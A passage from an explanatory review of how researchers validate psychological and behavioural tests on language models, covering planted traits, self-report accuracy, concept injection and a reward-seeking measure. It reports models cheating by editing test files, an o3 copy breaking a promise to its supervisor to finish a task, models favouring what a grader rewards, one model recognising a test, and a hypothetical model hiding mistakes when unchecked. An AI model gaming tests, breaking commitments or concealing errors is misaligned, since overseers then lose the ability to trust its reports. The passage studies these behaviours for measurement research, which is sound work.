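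Even six overstates the number of independent models, because four are versions of Gemma 3 in two sizes, with and without extra training that prepares them for compression, and the other two both come from Meta. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that six models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary, and they limit their conclusions about format and misreading to the models they tested.

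### A result that spread and one that didn't

When they used separate prompts, Marks and Vollberg found the curved ratings of wins and losses described earlier in all nine chat models they tested. The exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, where 1 would be a straight line. Eight of the nine models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate the two about equally. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2.

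If the nine models were independent and each was equally likely to lean towards gains or losses, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur 4% of the time. But three of the models come from OpenAI and two from Meta. If we count developers instead, five have models that lean towards gains, and the sixth, Meta, has models that disagree with each other. Without Meta, the split is five to none, which would occur 6% of the time on the same assumptions. The evidence is still good, especially for the curve, which had no exceptions.

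The result replicated with nine models, but changing the procedure to a joint list still produced nearly straight lines. A replication in one row of the table therefore can't substitute for a replication in another.

The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, depended on the model. Griffin and colleagues reported the effect in one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models in 2023. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for it in four newer, small models. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one statement repeated in every feed. It then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. In separate runs it rated importance, interest and sentiment instead, to check whether repetition raised every rating.

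Repetition affected ratings differently in each of the four models. It raised truth ratings specifically in Gemma 3 4B, as in the original study, but raised ratings of every kind in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lower on other scales. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings. Changing the temperature of the three open models made almost no difference. With 336,000 ratings, random variation in the sampled responses is unlikely to explain these patterns, but each model comes from a single training run, so training another model with the same recipe might produce a different pattern.

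These results don't refute Griffin and colleagues' claim about their own model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Bouleimen and colleagues changed the task as well as the models, and nobody outside OpenAI can now test the old model on the new feeds. Researchers could still give the four newer models the original task. If their patterns were the same as on the feeds, the social media setting would be an unlikely cause of the differences between the two studies.

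## Can a test be checked on models whose traits are known?

A result that replicates in nine models can still be mislabeled. For example, all nine may score as anxious only because they tend to choose high numbers. Testing a model whose level of anxiety was already known would expose the mistake, while repeating the test on a tenth model may not.

Such a check is based on the causal definition of validity that Lin takes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). Under this definition, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which measures temperature because changes in temperature change the reading.

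This definition doesn't mention correlations. Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of theory?*, explain why with an example from the 2004 paper. If a set of rods all have the same length, the correlation between their length and a metre stick's readings is undefined, but the metre stick still measures length. Similarly, a correlation across models is undefined when there is only one model, but a test could still measure that model's trait.

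The account is hard to apply to people because psychologists can't make someone conscientious for an afternoon. They can compare groups that probably differ, and Ramminger and Jacobs suggest air traffic controllers and graphic designers, but such groups differ in many other ways too. With a language model, researchers can sometimes set the attribute themselves. In the notation used earlier for prices, they can then estimate

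E[S | do(A = 1)] − E[S | do(A = 0)]

where S is the test score and A is 1 if they have given the model the trait. According to *Causal Rasch models*, anyone who calls a test valid is committed to predicting that manipulating the attribute will change the score as the theory expects.

### Telling a model to have the trait

A persona prompt is the easiest way to set a model's trait level. Serapio-García and colleagues found that most models' scores follow the level the prompt requests. But a model prompted with "you are extremely anxious" can agree with "I worry about things" simply by following the instruction.

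Plisiecki and colleagues found that such prompts can change a model's answers a great deal without changing its own tendency. When models answered as a typical person instead of as themselves, average agreement with items about distress, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.47 in the quarter of models least willing to claim distress, but only from 0.54 to 0.58 in the most willing quarter. The prompt narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.35 to 0.11, although no model's weights had changed.

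Persona prompts are still useful for a first check. If a prompt describing an extremely anxious character doesn't raise the anxiety score, the items or the scoring code are probably faulty.

### Training the trait in

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, so the trait can appear without any instruction in the context window. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to instill preferences that a model couldn't have guessed.

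They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of some kind. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher total

Σᵢ ωᵢoᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained only the choices, never the weights.

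They first checked that the models had learned the intended preferences. The weights they inferred from the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate runs, they asked the models to report how heavily each attribute weighed in their choices. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models were using. Reports from the same models before fine-tuning correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

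The training had therefore changed both the preferences and the reports, but Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have separately instilled a disposition to choose in a certain way and a disposition to describe that way of choosing. The reports would then be accurate but would not meet the causal account's requirement that they depend on the preferences.

The two dispositions can come apart. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and saved copies during training:

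| Training steps | Choices and intended preferences | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A researcher would have judged the self-report test poor if they had checked it on the earlier copy, but good if they had used the later one. In versions with 4 and 8 billion weights, the choices eventually followed the intended preferences about as closely, but the self-reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices.

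Self-reports do much worse on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates across situations. When the models were asked about AI agents in general instead, the correlation was 0.16. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the two figures to 0.24 and 0.28, so asking a model about itself still gave no advantage.

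Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 for preferences they hadn't planted, when the models chose on behalf of new characters. But a model could weigh price heavily when choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, and report doing so, just because most shoppers care about price. The random weights ruled out this explanation only for the planted preferences. For the others, a researcher needs a control like Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general.

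### What does the grader want?

Some traits are easier to measure by changing what a model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to help users.

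Højmark and colleagues separated the two by creating a conflict. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, from a fictional world in which graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another. One style, the list comprehension, packs a loop into a single expression. They fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

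R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive value means the model favours the grader's preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the style that users preferred.

To test the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early form of the method, which used documents about only one party's preferences, failed this check. The scores shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because a model trained to please the leadership would infer that the leadership shared the preferences it had learned about. The researchers might not have noticed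 this problem if they had started with a model whose aims were unknown.

When the parties' preferences conflicted, the method identified the right party for all three models on short Python tasks. The model trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders beforehand and separate checks had shown that this model learned its role least well. They may be right, but a validation study can't fail if researchers can always attribute a miss to poor training of the trait. It would be safer to decide beforehand how strongly a model must show the trait on an independent measure to count as having it.

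Two models from another organisation, Redwood Research, provided a better check. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had revised their method many times, but not to fit these models. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original, and 15 points in its version of Kimi K2.5, against 2 in the original.

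They then applied the method to o3, an OpenAI model, using copies saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

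| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader than the early copy's did. Fine-tuning on documents may also have side effects. Both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. Comparing the two beliefs removes such an effect only if it is equally strong under both. All the copies come from one training run, so another run might not show the same trend.

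### Injecting a concept

The most direct way to set a model's state is to change its internal activity, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this to test whether Claude models could report such a state. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference, which served as a representation of the concept, to the model's activity while asking whether the model detected an injected thought.

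A response counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, a model could write "ocean" and then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% is for the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it may be slightly too high.

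Injections might simply make a model say yes more often, much as response bias can inflate a questionnaire score. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and the share of yes answers didn't rise.

A model's denial is weak evidence that a state is absent, because the same model may report the state under another prompt or after a little training. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied an injection in its text, even though its internal activity carried a clear signal that faded in the final layers. When they added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%,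 while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% without false alarms.

It is also unclear what the model detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a simpler explanation, investigated by Lederman and Mahowald, that the injection makes the preceding text look unusual to the model and the model reacts to that. An injected concept is also a momentary state, not a lasting trait. To validate a test of caution, a researcher could inject a representation of caution while the model chose between gambles, with the option labels balanced. If the injection only made the model write careful-sounding words, its choices wouldn't change.

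### Ten models with the trait and ten without

Suppose a researcher has written a test of whether a model hides its mistakes from users. The researcher fine-tunes ten models to hide mistakes and ten others to do the same tasks and admit their mistakes. The test flags any model that scores above a limit, which the researcher set beforehand using other models. The results are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
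|---|---|---|
| Trait planted | 8 | 2 |
| No trait planted | 1 | 9 |

The hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%, so a flag is 80 / 10 = 8 times as likely from a model with the trait as from one without it. This ratio shows how much a flag should change the researcher's opinion of a new model:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 8

If the researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model hides its mistakes, the odds are 1 to 9. If the test flags the model, the odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. A flag would raise an initial probability of 50% to 89%. If the test doesn't flag the model, the odds are multiplied by 20/90, and an initial probability of 10% falls to about 2%.

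Twenty models are too few to make these figures precise. The 95% intervals run from 44% to 97% for the hit rate and from 0.3% to 45% for the false alarm rate. By a standard approximation, the interval for the ratio of 8 runs from 1.2 to 53. A flag could therefore raise the 10% to anywhere from 12% to 85%. The table is good evidence that the test does better than chance (p = 0.005), but it is little help in interpreting a flag on one new model.

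Running the test more often on the same 20 models wouldn't help much, because the number of models limits the precision. Even ten hits out of ten would be compatible with a true hit rate of 69%. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, the ratio would lie between about 4.4 and 14.5, and the 10% would become 33% to 62%.

These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but twenty fine-tuned copies of one open model are not. The researcher should therefore use several base models and several sets of examples, as well as different random seeds. Otherwise the table shows only how well the test works on models derived from one base model, and the model of interest may not be one of them.

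### Is a planted trait like a natural one?

A planted trait may be much cruder than one that emerges from ordinary training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single adapter of the simplest kind (a small addition to a model's weights) was enough to make a model describe a behaviour it had learned from examples. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the whole effect. A natural tendency to hide mistakes might be weaker, have many exceptions and depend on the situation. Højmark and colleagues concede that their planted preferences may be surface-level patterns.

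Researchers can reduce this problem by planting weaker traits. They could mix the examples of hidden mistakes with ordinary ones in different proportions, and report the smallest share at which the test still detects the trait. They can also test models that acquired the trait in another way, as Redwood's models did. Another option is to compare models before and after ordinary post-training, though it is less certain what changed. Plisiecki and colleagues made this comparison, and in one 35-billion-weight model, willingness to claim distress and flaws fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Like the rise in warm self-description, this drop may only be a change in how the model talks about itself.

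Another objection is that the training may teach the vocabulary of the test. A model trained on sentences about concealing errors may agree with similar sentences on a questionnaire without concealing anything. Højmark and colleagues guarded against a related problem by writing documents that describe what graders and users prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences. The imagined study could add ten decoys, which are models trained to talk about hiding mistakes but still admit their own. If the test flags seven of them as concealing errors, it mainly measures how models talk about hiding mistakes.

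Training a model to answer the test better may be a good way to build a model that explains itself, but it produces a different model from the one the researcher set out to measure. When Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to state the correct weights for half of the characters, the reports for the other half improved to correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the trained models' predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

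Finally, a test that detects planted cases may miss others. The 80% hit rate applies only to the kinds of concealment the researcher thought to plant. A model that hides mistakes only when it expects nobody to check might pass every time. A failure is therefore usually more informative than a success. If a test misses a strong trait that an independent measure confirms, there is little reason to trust it to detect a faint one. Success with planted cases shows only that the test can detect traits like those.

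Planting a trait also requires defining it. Ramminger and Jacobs describe Borgstede and Eggert's view that the main problem in psychological measurement is badly defined concepts, not hidden attributes. To plant "caution", one team might train its model to refuse risky requests while another trains its model to add warnings. If a test detected only the refusals, the teams would have to decide which behavior they meant by "caution".

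### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity can help show whether a correct score came about in the right way. Plunkett and colleagues couldn't establish that a model's reports about its preferences depend on the preferences themselves, so Atkinson and colleagues used internal activity to look for that dependence. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned one character's preferences from the same examples and made similar choices, but only one reported the preferences accurately.

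A small adapter stored the new preferences. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others (95% interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that the same stored information produced both their choices and their reports, as the causal account requires.

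Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work reliably for a single model. Similarity had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate reporters and 0.10 among the others. If similarity followed a bell curve in each group, a cutoff of 0.20 would identify about 70% of the accurate reporters and wrongly accept about 12% of the others. All the accurate reporters were built on the later copy of Qwen3-32B, and all the others on the earlier copy, so the 64 models aren't independent cases. The main comparison can't fully separate accurate reporting from other differences between the two copies.

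Developers have begun to use internal evidence on their leading models, and Højmark and colleagues cite two findings from Anthropic. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The Fable 5 result is closer to the causal standard because Anthropic altered the internal state and observed the effect. The 5% figure comes from a detector, so interpreting it requires the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, just as with a questionnaire.

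As of late 2026, evidence from a model's internal activity is most useful for checking a behavioural test when researchers already know the answer. They can't yet use it to certify a single model's score for a trait that nobody planted. Researchers outside the companies that host models such as Claude and GPT also can't read those models' internal activity, so they have to develop these checks on open models and then find out from behaviour alone whether the test still works on a hosted one.
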